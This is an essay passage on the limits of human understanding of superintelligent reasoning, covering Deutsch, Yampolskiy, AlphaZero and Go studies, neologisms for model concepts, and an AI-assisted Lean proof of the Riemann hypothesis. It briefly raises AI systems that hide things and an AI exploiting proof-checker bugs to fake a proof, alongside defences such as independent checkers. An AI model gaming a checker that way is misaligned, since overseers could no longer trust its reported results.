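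One danger of a simplified explanation is that somebody has to decide which parts matter. Rao distinguishes average error from worst-case error, and an explanation can have a low average error but a high worst-case error. An explanation that matches what a system does in 999 cases out of 1,000 is accurate enough for most purposes, unless the system does something terrible in the remaining case. People who use a simplified explanation assume that it leaves out nothing important. That assumption is usually safe for a mortgage model, but much less so for a system that has reasons to hide something.

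### Limits in the listener

Yampolskiy argues for incomprehensibility by treating an ideal explanation of a decision as a proof that the decision was correct. For example, a chess program could explain why it sacrificed its queen by showing that the sacrifice forces checkmate in 12 moves. But proofs can be any length, so some will be too long or complicated for anyone to follow. Putting them in a familiar form wouldn't help much. An engineer could in principle turn a neural network into an enormous tree of "if" statements, and people could read every line without understanding the whole.

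He adds that some ideas demand more intelligence than any person has, and predicts that people won't be able to understand concepts that need an IQ above 250, because nobody has ever scored that high. This is a weak argument, since an IQ score ranks a person against other people. On the usual scale, 250 is ten standard deviations above average, a score so rare that we would expect nobody in history to have reached it. The lack of such scores results from how the scale works and isn't evidence about which concepts people can learn.

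Yampolskiy's appeal to the logician Kurt Gödel has a different flaw, which is that Gödel's theorem limits a superintelligence as much as it limits a human. Gödel proved that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, provided that a computer could list the axioms. Neither a human nor a superintelligence can prove such a statement from those axioms. Yampolskiy reasons that if decisions correspond to statements and explanations to proofs, some decisions have no explanation, but he admits that the correspondence need not preserve what the decisions are about.

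The philosopher Colin McGinn argues that a mind's makeup can prevent it from ever forming certain concepts or theories, a condition he calls cognitive closure. His main candidate for humans is the question of how brains produce consciousness. People know their experiences through introspection and brains through observation, and McGinn thinks that neither could supply the concept that links the two. He suspects that free will, meaning and personal identity may also be closed to humans. He doesn't think anything supernatural is involved, and believes that a differently built mind might find the answers easy.

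Cognitive closure would put humans in the same position as the dog at the vet's counter, who could not use an explanation even if offered one. But it is hard to tell whether people are closed to a problem or just haven't solved it. They failed to explain heredity for thousands of years before they succeeded. McGinn's argument rests on more than a lack of progress, but it requires new concepts to stay fairly close to what people observe or introspect, and physicists have formed some that seem very far from either. Even if he is right about consciousness, a superintelligence could run a power grid or design a vaccine without using any idea that is closed to humans.

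### Charlesworth's theorem

Yampolskiy also cites a theorem by the mathematician Arthur Charlesworth on what an agent can prove about software. Charlesworth (2014), in *The Comprehensibility Theorem and the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*, states it in terms of halting problems, which involve determining whether a given program will ever stop. These can be very hard even for short programs. A program of fewer than two dozen lines can search for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem and stop if it finds one, but mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove that it would never stop.

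Suppose some software gives verdicts on halting problems. According to the theorem, if an agent can correctly deduce certain facts about whether those verdicts are correct, it can also correctly deduce that the software is less capable than the agent in one respect, which is that there is at least one halting problem that the agent settles with a proof and the software doesn't settle correctly. So if the software matches the agent at halting problems, the agent cannot deduce all those facts about it. The agent may be a person, a robot or a group of people with computers, and it may make many mistakes about other things.

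The proof relies on a new program, built from the software, that runs the software to get a verdict on whether the program itself will stop, then does the opposite. It loops for ever if the verdict is that it will stop, stops if the verdict is that it will loop, and waits for ever if no verdict comes. The software must therefore either get this program wrong or give no verdict. An agent that can prove the verdict wrong knows that the opposite is true, and an agent that can prove there is no wrong verdict knows that the program will wait for ever. Either way, the agent has settled a problem that the software could not. Charlesworth warns that this informal version can lead to paradox because it leaves "correct proof" undefined, and he replaces it with a version about formal proofs.

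The theorem supports a limit on what people can prove about software as capable as themselves, even if that software isn't a superintelligence. But the agent has to be able to supply proofs about every one of the infinitely many programs that anyone might give the software. Someone could fail to do that and still follow every decision the software ever made in practice. Charlesworth used the word "understand" in the 2006 version of the theorem and removed it from the 2014 version for greater clarity. To connect the theorem with understanding again, he needs an assumption he calls Knuth's Thesis, after the computer scientist Donald Knuth. According to this thesis, fully understanding something in the physical world requires being able to make deductions about a program that accurately simulates it, but people understand a good deal without meeting that standard.

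### Deutsch's case against a ceiling

In *Surviving the Cosmos*, a 2016 episode of the Waking Up podcast, Sam Harris asked David Deutsch whether a superintelligent alien who tried to teach humans everything might get no further than Deutsch would teaching quantum computing to a chicken. Deutsch said the alien would get much further.

The first premise is that a universal computer can simulate any physical process. Such a computer can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given the right program and enough memory and time. Alan Turing described one in 1936, and an ordinary laptop is one apart from its limited memory. In an essay excerpted in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, Deutsch writes that the claim about all physical processes "remained a guess until the 1980s", when he proved it from quantum theory. Brains are physical, so a universal computer could simulate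 them, and he regards the human brain as universal too. If he is right, an alien's brain or an AI could be faster or have more memory, but it couldn't process information in a way that a human brain couldn't.

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, David Deutsch discussed an idea he attributes to the astronomer Martin Rees, that aliens might have hardware suited to concepts beyond quantum mechanics that humans cannot grasp, just as apes cannot grasp quantum mechanics. Deutsch answered that such hardware could only be another computer, and that a device that calculated the same signals and passed them to the rest of a human brain would do the same job.

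The second premise is that humans are universal explainers, meaning they can create and understand any explanation that anything else can. This doesn't follow from the first premise, because laptops are also universal computers and Deutsch doesn't think they explain anything. He thinks people and chimpanzees differ mainly in their programs, and he guesses that surgeons who could rewire a chimpanzee's brain neuron by neuron could turn it into a person. In his view, the human program can guess at explanations and criticise them, and a creature has this ability either in full or not at all.

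His interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, suggested cats as an intermediate case. A cat that has never seen another cat open a door may climb onto a counter and jump on the handle, which looks like forming a theory and testing it. Deutsch replied that a wolf chasing a rabbit also meets a pattern of trees it has never seen, and that its genes supply a sophisticated program for dealing with it. He said cats and wolves can behave in complicated new ways but can't tell each other stories about what they did, and he regards storytelling as the same kind of activity as explaining.

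If both premises are true, anything explicable can be explained to a human, given enough time and memory. The dog comparison then fails, because humans have crossed a threshold that dogs have not, and no similar threshold separates humans from a superintelligence. This would hold however clever the dogs were and however far humans fell behind the superintelligence.

History gives Deutsch some support. For most of their existence, humans had much the same brains as today but made hardly any progress from one millennium to the next, which he blames on their cultures. Brains that evolved to find food on the savannah can also handle quantum mechanics, so their reach extends far beyond what evolution shaped them for, but this doesn't show that it has no limit.

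Deutsch also argues, more abstractly, that anyone can claim any problem lies beyond human understanding, so the claim is worthless without an explanation of why the limit exists. That is a good reply to vague pessimism, but it only shifts the burden of proof. Nobody has defined universal explanation as exactly as Turing defined universal computation, and Deutsch told Patel that no experiment could prove his theory wrong.

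### Three objections and Deutsch's replies

Deutsch concedes that humans die and that they lack the unlimited memory a truly universal computer needs. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said that he and Patel would probably both be dead in a hundred years, which limits how many conversations they can have. He added that nobody could solve some versions of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a list of cities, within the age of the universe. But he distinguishes limits of memory and time from limits on what kinds of thinking are possible. Writing and working in groups have already extended people's memory and speed, and he expects technology to add more of both directly to the brain (see "Brain-computer interfaces and the bandwidth argument"). Patel doubted that anyone could do that easily.

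A second objection is that a person can carry out the steps of a computation without understanding it. Someone with enough paper could work through a superintelligence's program by hand, one instruction at a time, and get the right answer with no idea why it was right. Deutsch agrees that there is a difference. In TNO's *David Deutsch on the development and application of AI* (2022), an interview by a Dutch research organisation, he says that a chess program that beats the world champion couldn't write a book about how it won, because it "doesn't know what it's done". The person with the paper would be in the same position. Deutsch replies that people don't think like that. They understand by guessing and criticising, and they could do the same with a superintelligence's ideas. This reply depends entirely on the second premise. The universality of computers is the better established part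 of his case, but it doesn't show that people can understand everything.

Patel's main objection was that people differ in what they can learn. He cited a survey in which 21 to 24% of Americans were at the lowest level of literacy, unable to find the expiry date on a driving licence or add up a bank deposit slip, and asked whether they could explain quantum computing if they wanted to. Deutsch said they could, except for people with brain defects. He argued that a problem affecting 24% of the population must lie in software, meaning what people have learned and want to learn. An acquaintance of his would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn it. Some of Deutsch's relatives had to move abroad and quickly learned languages they had never expected to speak.

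Patel then brought up identical twins raised in different families, whose IQ scores correlate at about 0.8. Deutsch replied that some unknown feature of how adults treat children, perhaps between the ages of three and a half and four and a half, might determine IQ and also be similar for twins. This is possible, but he had no evidence for it, and Patel was right to find it strained. Neither the twin correlation nor the survey shows a ceiling, though. The survey measured what people could do, and the twin studies suggest that inherited differences affect test performance. To find a ceiling, researchers would have to show that some people cannot learn a subject however much good teaching they get. Deutsch would need to show that even the slowest learners eventually learn it, but he only asserts this.

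### When a limit of time becomes a limit of kind

Deutsch and Yampolskiy disagree about how much humans' practical limits matter, but their positions are closer than they sound. Yampolskiy grants that with infinite time, humans would in theory belong to the same class of computing machine as a superintelligence. He thinks they fall into a lower class in practice, because people can hold about seven items in short-term memory and a machine might hold a trillion. He compares humans to the simplest machines in computer science, whose fixed memory prevents them from doing things other machines can, such as checking that every bracket in an arbitrarily long formula has a partner. Deutsch also accepts that memory and speed limit what people can do.

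An explanation could be too long for any one person to read. Someone who read 250 words a minute for 16 hours a day, every day for 60 years, would get through about five billion words, or half of a ten-billion-word explanation. A thousand readers could divide it up and finish in about six weeks, but each would know only a thousandth of it. They would understand it as a group only if each could summarise their part in a form the others could use, which again depends on whether the explanation can be compressed.

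People already get round the limit of seven items in this way. A mathematician can follow a proof of several hundred pages because each intermediate result, once established, becomes a single thing to remember. Length is not a serious barrier when an argument breaks into parts that people can name and reuse. It is much harder to understand a single step that depends on thousands of facts that all affect each other and that nobody can group. A reader could check such a step with a computer but could not see why it works. "Knowing that a result is right without knowing why" discusses such cases.

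To make his case, Yampolskiy would need to show that good decisions often depend on steps like that, and that no better concept would simplify them. The best evidence would be a machine that could teach people almost anything except how to follow one particular kind of reasoning, which other machines learned and used successfully. That would be a reason to believe human understanding has a limit, even though no human could say what lay beyond it. Deutsch would need to show that important reasoning always breaks into parts that people can manage, or that people can always find concepts that make it do so. This has often been true in science, but scientists tend to choose problems they have some hope of understanding, so their record may make the world look more explicable than it is.

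Speed can also put reasoning almost beyond humans, even when they could follow it given enough time. On the Waking Up podcast, Harris imagined AIs that think a million times faster than people, so that a week of their thinking would equal 20,000 years of human thought. Deutsch answered that before they had done 20,000 years of thinking they would have done one year, and at that point "they would like to take us along with them". People could then catch up a little at a time. His answer requires the AIs to want to explain themselves and to wait while humans learn. If a decision takes effect this afternoon and a human needs ten years to understand it, the human is no better placed this afternoon than a dog. Unlike a dog, though, the human might eventually understand the decision and object to the next one like it.

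## Concepts that humans do not have

Deutsch's hope that faster minds would take people along with them assumes that people could learn whatever those minds had to teach. Even a patient superintelligence that was willing to explain itself might have reasons that involve concepts its listeners lack. No explanation would help the dog at the vet's counter understand the bill, because it lacks the concepts. Cognitive closure would make this problem permanent for humans in some subjects. Even where people could eventually learn a concept, they may have to instruct a system that already has it before they learn it themselves.

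### Ants giving orders to humans

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer examines such instructions. He is interested in alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. No human can give an example of an option that no human could have thought of, so he imagines that ants have somehow got humans to serve them. He writes seven short memoirs by humans who do what the ants would want, as judged by the ants' own concepts.

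In the first memoir, humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters. When the ants start dying for no obvious reason, the humans do not know what to do, because studying disease was not one of their tasks. In the second, the humans may act as they like and get deep satisfaction from killing an anteater close to a colony. They cover much of the land with anteater farms so that they have anteaters to release beside the ants and spear. The ants could not have forbidden this in advance, and nobody can explain it to them afterwards, because ants cannot form the concept of an anteater farm.

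Three of the memoirs describe the obvious remedy, which is to limit the humans to things that ants understand, and in all three the ants die in large numbers. Humans who study disease in their spare time, but still do only the old tasks, identify the fungus that is killing the ants and do nothing about it. Humans who may only pass on information can tell the ants where food and predators are but can't explain infection. Humans who may act, but only in ways an ant would recognise, can steer a sick ant away from its colony but can't develop an antifungal drug.

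Two memoirs give the humans more freedom. In one, the humans may change anything except the ant hill, which is sacred. They fill other planets with laboratories that protect the ants from disease and meteorites, but the ants can never leave Earth, since a hill on another planet would have to be slightly different. In the other, a council of humans tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It decides, after some controversy, that they would like to travel at close to the speed of light and watch other colonies develop at high speed. Conitzer doubts that the council's question has an answer, because ants that could understand such an option would no longer be much like ants.

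The ants would face this difficulty even if the humans were friendly and obedient. If the ants allow only methods they understand, they give up most of what the humans could do for them. If they allow any method, they can't rule out the harmful ones, because they can't describe them. And if they let the humans interpret their wishes, the humans in effect decide what is good for ants.

How far this applies to people depends on whether they can learn new concepts, which the ants in the story cannot. Suppose a man from 1700 could give orders to a modern doctor. "Balance my humours" would be useless, and allowing only remedies the man has heard of would rule out antibiotics. But the doctor could show him bacteria under a microscope, and within a few weeks the man could give much better instructions. Conitzer considers whether everything important might be within what humans can learn, and asks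 how anyone could be confident that it is. He suggests that quantum physics may already be near the limit, since a century of work has brought little progress towards an intuitive understanding of it. Deutsch would count quantum physics as a success, and he has the better case, because physicists apply the theory to new problems every day. Someone who can follow a theory well enough to do that understands it, even without an intuitive feel for it.

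### Lions and untranslatable languages

Philosophers have argued about whether one creature's concepts could be entirely out of another's reach. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote, "If a lion could talk, we could not understand him." Just before this, he describes a country with strange traditions, where a visitor who has mastered the language still can't understand the people. On a common reading, words get their meaning from the activities people use them in, so a speaker whose life was completely different from ours would baffle us even in fluent English. Lions are not cleverer than people, so if Wittgenstein was right, a different way of living can prevent understanding even without a gap in intelligence.

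The American philosopher Donald Davidson argued in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) that the idea of a wholly untranslatable set of concepts makes no sense. Someone who hears unfamiliar noises needs a reason to think they are a language. The listener finds one by matching noises to circumstances, for instance by noticing that people make a certain sound when it rains. This works only if the listener assumes that the speakers are right about most ordinary things. If none of the noises could be translated, nothing would count as evidence that they were speech, or that the creatures making them had beliefs.

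Davidson reached a weaker conclusion about partial failures, where most of a language translates but some of it doesn't. He argued that no sharp line then separates having a different concept from having the same concept but different beliefs. This doesn't show that every word has a translation or that every listener could learn every concept, so his argument doesn't cover the case that matters for the dog comparison. In Conitzer's example, humans can talk to the ants about food but not about fungus. Similarly, a superintelligence could discuss the weather and the tax code in plain English, which would settle that it had a language, and still have reasons for a reactor design that nobody could follow.

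Thomas Nagel rejected Donald Davidson's argument that it is meaningless to suspect there are truths we could never understand. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Nagel imagined a world whose inhabitants all have a permanent mental age of nine and cannot learn general relativity. If one of them suspected that there were truths none of them could ever understand, he would be right. A philosopher among them who used Davidson's argument to call the suspicion meaningless would be wrong.

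### Whether different minds arrive at the same concepts

If machines and people share most of their concepts, people have fewer new ones to learn. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, named after Plato's belief in a single reality behind appearances. A representation is the list of numbers that a neural network computes internally for an input such as a photograph. According to the hypothesis, the representations of different networks become more alike as the networks become larger and more capable, even when one handles pictures and another handles text, because they are all modelling the same world. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) extends the idea to people. If brains also model that world, better networks should resemble brains more closely.

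Researchers compare two networks by giving both the same items, such as photographs and their captions, and checking whether both place the same ones close together. If both put a wolf near a husky and far from a teapot, their arrangements match to that extent. Researchers can't compare the networks' numbers directly, because two networks may store the same information in different ways.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", but grants that there is no consensus on what the networks are converging towards. Other researchers think some of the measured similarity is an illusion. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) re-examined the claim because of a concern, explained in *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), that larger networks offer more ways for two representations to match by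 chance. *The Platonic Brain* (2026) reports that the overall layouts largely stop converging under closer examination, though items still tend to have the same nearest neighbours across networks. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) disputes the finding about overall layouts. It also corrected for chance, and found that large-scale relations between items are similar across networks and become more similar as the networks become more capable. This similarity weakens considerably when the test also requires distances to match.

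*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), which offers the most direct evidence on reasoning, compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The models were most alike in the stages that process the input, before they settle on an answer, and on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. On a widely used measure of similarity, untrained networks scored 0.864 and trained ones 0.612, so two networks can score high because they are built alike, even if neither has learned anything.

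Some real agreement probably remains after these corrections, but it is modest. A four-year-old and a vet would both say that dogs are more like wolves than teapots, even though the vet has hundreds of concepts that the child lacks. Most of these networks also learned from pictures and text that people made, so any resemblance to human thinking may come from the data.

Chess offers a cleaner test, because Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself and never saw a human game. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, researchers could still read many human chess concepts from its network. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could identify human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy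 from its early layers, but with only 50 to 65% accuracy from its deeper layers. Human concepts seem to fade in these deeper layers, which matter most for playing well.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people don't have and tried to teach them to some of the world's best chess players. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that one player, human or machine, can pass to another to help with a task.

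AlphaZero combines a network, which judges positions and suggests moves, with a search that plays out possible continuations. For any position, the search produces a preferred line of play and several inferior ones. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's internal numbers, and that a line of play expresses the concept if it scores highly in that direction. Write *z* for the list of numbers the network computes at one position, and *v* for a list of weights, one for each number. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results gives a score, *v·z*. They looked for weights that satisfied

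*v·z*(preferred line, step *t*) ≥ *v·z*(inferior line, step *t*), for every step *t*.

Many sets of weights would do this, so they chose the one with the smallest total size. This choice tends to set most weights to zero, which leaves a compact concept. They reversed the inequality for plans that work by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece. They ran this search on positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger, disagreed about the best move, because such positions were likely to involve ideas that AlphaZero had learned late in training.

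Most of the resulting candidates were useless or already familiar. To test whether a concept could be taught, the researchers collected positions that illustrated it. They then took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than a fifth of those positions, trained this "student" on some of them, and tested it on the rest. Students learned a concept faster from its own positions than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. This test eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

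The novelty filter compared AlphaZero's games with those of grandmasters. The researchers ran both sets through AlphaZero's network and found that, in one late layer, its own games varied along 8,269 independent directions and the human games along 7,857. They then tried to rebuild each concept from the main directions in each set. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions rebuilt it more accurately than the human ones however many directions were used, which removed another 27.1%. This definition of novelty is reasonable but narrow, because it picks out ideas missing from AlphaZero's representation of human games, and a grandmaster may know an idea without ever having played it.

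Four grandmasters took part, all current or former holders of a world championship title. Each first tried to find the best move in puzzles illustrating three or four concepts, with four puzzles each. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles and attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. One player went from 0 correct out of 12 to 5 out of 12, another from 4 to 7, and a third from 3 to 5. The fourth went from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Together they solved 25% of the puzzles before studying AlphaZero's play and 47% afterwards. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

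In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a sensible central square. AlphaZero reached the same square by a seemingly wasteful route. It first moved the bishop two squares further, tempting the opponent to chase it off with a pawn, and then brought it back. The pawn's advance weakened the defences around the opposing king, which let AlphaZero sacrifice its queen several moves later and come out ahead. Without that advance, the same sacrifice would have lost. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles at first and later solved two of four new ones. The grandmaster found another of AlphaZero's plans useful but "not natural".

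The experiment was very small, with four players and about fifty puzzles at each stage, and Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept. The new puzzles may have been easier by chance. The players may also have learned only to look for strange moves, whatever the concept. The researchers think this is less likely with players who search for strange moves professionally, but they could have tested it by showing some grandmasters random examples of AlphaZero's play, as they did with the student networks. An answer was marked correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so a player could be right for a different reason than AlphaZero's.

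Still, the grandmasters applied something to positions they hadn't seen, which is the test of comprehension, and they did it without any explanation in words. The researchers could not say exactly what the puzzles for one concept had in common, and they warn that their descriptions may miss some of its depth. The experiment is therefore evidence that people can partly learn a machine's concept before anyone can state it. It is less informative about concepts that people cannot learn, because the first filter kept only those that a weaker chess program could pick up from examples.

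### Go after AlphaGo

The board game Go provides a much larger sample. In March 2016 AlphaGo, another DeepMind program, beat the former world champion Lee Sedol. Its move 37 in the second game surprised Lee and the commentators. AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing that move at 1 in 10,000, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*. A year later the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie, lost 3–0 to a newer version. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes him as saying that after thousands of years "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go".

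Human players then improved. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, used a superhuman program to grade 5.8 million moves professionals played between 1950 and 2021. The quality of play had changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017. Players also began to leave known sequences earlier in the game.

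The players might simply have memorised the program's moves, so Shin and colleagues tested for this. About 60% of human moves differed from the program's choice, and those moves had improved too. By move 21, 99% of games have reached a sequence never played before, so nobody could have memorised the right reply, yet the quality of play also rose between moves 21 and 50. Players also responded better when an opponent departed from the program's recommendations. Memorising may explain part of the improvement, but players had evidently learned something that carried over to new positions.

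The timing of Go players' improvement suggests that analysis tools helped them more than AlphaGo's games did. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) found little change after AlphaGo first appeared, when players could only study its games. They improved once they had open-source programs with analysis tools, which let them explore how a program assessed any position they liked. *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment that supports this. Go players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to such programs, did not improve significantly, while their peers outside the army did.

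The programs supplied assessments and moves but no reasons, so the players had to work those out for themselves. In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) studied the standard opening patterns that professionals play in the corners of the board. One pattern that had almost never appeared before 2017 became the most popular and soon made up 18.7% of those played. Players in the top tenth changed their habits more than those in the bottom tenth, which Choi and colleagues attribute to a better grasp of what the program's suggestions meant. Play also became less varied, with the four most common patterns rising from between 8 and 13% of the total before 2017 to as much as 37% afterwards.

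That loss of variety could mean that players have all come to understand the same things about the game or that they are all copying the same programs, and both are probably happening. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that professionals now train every day by reproducing a program's moves instead of developing a style of their own. They are still much weaker than the best programs. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* gives AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, a rating of 5,185, while no human has exceeded 3,900. By the usual rating formula, a player at 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600 against it. Go players have learned from the programs, but nobody can yet say how much of the remaining gap is due to concepts a person could learn and how much to calculation too long for a person to carry out.

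### New words for machine concepts

Chess and Go players could learn from examples because their games supply thousands, each with a clear result. In most other subjects, people pass on concepts in words. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, therefore propose inventing words for concepts that machines have and people don't, and for human concepts that machines get wrong. A single word is easier to build on than a long description, though they accept that a long enough description in ordinary English might capture any concept. People who had to describe a house every time they mentioned one would find it hard to come up with the concept of a houseboat. Using a new word also helps researchers remember that what a network treats as "sentiment" may differ from what people mean by it.

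Their method adds one word to the vocabulary of a language model, which stores every word as a list of numbers. The researchers put the new word into requests, pair each request with a preferred and a rejected response, and adjust only the new word's numbers until the model favours the preferred kind. One word they trained meant roughly "make sure of the length". Gemma, a small Google model, never met the length limits in their test when they asked in plain English, but it often did when they used the new word. Another word made its answers more varied.

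Both of those words convey human ideas to the machine, while a third stood for whatever Gemma itself rates as a good response. When the researchers asked for responses that were extremely good in this sense, Gemma wrote effusive ones and rated them 3.8 out of 5 on average. When they asked for the opposite, it tended to refuse, and the average rating was 3.2. The researchers learned something about Gemma's preferences this way, but nothing that ordinary English can't express.

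Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, asked the model Gemma what its new words meant. They first trained words for seven simple ideas, such as flattery and single-sentence answers. On average, the words moved Gemma's behaviour 92% of the way from its usual style to that of the training examples. They then questioned Gemma about each word, had a stronger model condense the replies into a description, and used the description in place of the word. The descriptions moved Gemma's behaviour 83% of the way, so they captured most of what the words did.

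A description can work on the machine without telling a person what the word means. The description for the word that produced wrong answers called for fragments, random characters and misspellings. It made Gemma's answers even worse than the training examples, but a reader would not guess from it that the word meant "incorrect". Gemma also offered "lack" as a synonym for the word that produced single-sentence answers. "Give me a lack answer" means nothing to an English speaker, but it cut Gemma's answers from an average of about 43 sentences to 16. It also cut the answers of a larger Google model, which had never encountered the new word, from a median of 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms.

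They came closest to a concept without an English name with a new word for responses to which a stronger model assigns a higher probability than it does to a reference answer. Gemma produced such responses 28% of the time when the request included examples of them, and two-thirds of the time when it used the new word. A person can now ask for that quality by name, but neither of these papers tested whether a person could learn to recognise it, as the grandmasters partly learned to recognise AlphaZero's plans.

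## Knowing that a result is right without knowing why

People can verify that some results are correct without knowing why they are correct or learning the concepts behind them. If a machine factors 8,051 into 83 times 97, a child can confirm the answer by multiplying the two numbers, without knowing how the machine found them. In November 2026 mathematicians verified a proof of the most famous open problem in their subject before anyone could explain why it worked. The case is a good test of how far checking can make up for not understanding.

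### What a proof checker does

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann linked the irregular spacing of the prime numbers to the points where the zeta function equals zero. The Riemann hypothesis is that all these points, except some well-understood ones at the negative even numbers, lie on the vertical line in the complex plane where the real part (the horizontal coordinate) is ½. Mathematicians had tried to prove it for more than 160 years, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for a proof, as Yates (2026) recounts in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*.

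A formal proof is written in a language such as Lean, so that a program can check every step. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, someone could first define an even number as twice some whole number. They would then take two even numbers, 2*a* and 2*b*, give *a* + *b* as the whole number that the definition requires, and cite the rule that 2*a* + 2*b* = 2(*a* + *b*). A small program called the kernel confirms that the rule has already been proved, that it applies here, and that the result fits the definition. Longer proofs take the kernel more time but never require it to do anything harder than this, so it can check a proof that nobody understands.

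The kernel is software and can have bugs. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, describes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) how AI models became good at finding such bugs during 2026. People began to worry that an AI asked for a difficult proof might exploit a bug instead of finding a real proof. Breitner has not seen an AI do this unless somebody asked it to. Lean's users already ran important proofs through several checkers written by different people, since a bug in one would probably not be in the others. Breitner also built a checker, con-leche, that comes with a proof that it can never accept a false theorem. That proof assumes that ordinary set theory is sound, as nearly all mathematicians do. A superintelligence might be better at finding bugs in a checker than people are at fixing them, so a guarantee of this kind is worth more than a long record of catching mistakes.

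### Seventeen million lines

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's language model. The proof consisted of 175,187 files of Lean code, about 17 million lines, with no readable paper. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes him admitting that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Alpöge first said that a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages, but later called that figure a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) puts the real length at 60,000 pages.

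Eight days earlier, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had listed four questions to ask about any Lean proof produced by AI, summarised in Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026). Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean by the theorem? Does the code compile? Does it prove that statement? Does the proof pass only because of a bug in the kernel? Andrew Sutherland of MIT began running checks on the day of the release. His *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that one independent checker processed the entire proof in under half an hour.

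Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks. His *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that an independent checker examined all 1,484,729 definitions and results on which the theorems depend and found no errors. By the afternoon of 21 November, the maintainers of Lean and its main library, Mathlib, were satisfied on all four of Buzzard's points. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declares "full confidence" that the proof is correct. The final checks used an inert copy of the proof, which could not have run any malicious code hidden in the original files.

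So mathematicians knew within about a day that the Riemann hypothesis was true, but McBurnett quotes Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, released a rewritten proof of the same theorems. It has about 76,000 lines, making it more than 200 times shorter than the original, and it passed every checker Rubinstein ran on it. The group also released a longer edition for people to read. Rubinstein puts its length at 300,000 lines, while Dehaye (2026), in *News from the front lines of AI disruption*, puts it at 478,000.

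### How far people have got

The plan of the proof is fairly easy to describe. *How the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis is put together* (Naskręcki, 2026) divides it into one hard estimate and two well-understood steps that turn the estimate into the theorem. The estimate concerns the differences between running totals over the primes and their expected values. Certain combinations of these differences never rise much above the square root of *x* as *x* runs through a long stretch of numbers, such as from a million to a billion. Such stretches exist arbitrarily far along the number line. A zero to the right of Riemann's line would make the differences swing too widely to stay within this limit, so no such zero exists. Zeros on one side of the line have mirror images on the other, so there are none to the left either.

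The estimate itself is much harder to follow. It uses chains of theta lifts. A theta lift turns one highly symmetric function into another, and each chain has about √*x* of them, or about a thousand when *x* is a million. The argument also draws on several other advanced parts of number theory, and few people know all of them well.

Rubinstein's guide to the proof shows how much of it people understood in the first few days. He wrote it with Claude and two other AI systems, and by 22 November it ran to 265 pages. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from the main estimate, then breaks that estimate into thirteen hypotheses stated in terms a classical number theorist would recognise. It proves none of the thirteen outright. The Lean proof has no such gaps, so a reader of the guide still has to rely on the computer for these hypotheses.

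Others have continued this work. McBurnett lists a 45-page outline of the shortened proof by Rubinstein and a 73-page account by Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University, which specifies the steps it takes on trust. Hundreds of mathematicians attended Jack Thorne's talk on the proof in Cambridge on 1 December, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. The next day Olga Holtz posted *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (2026), which gives a short derivation from an average of a sum over primes and restates the remaining estimate in a cleaner form, but does not derive the arithmetic bound that the estimate needs. Twelve days after the release, people had a good account of how the theorem follows from the hard part, but no complete account of the hard part written for them.

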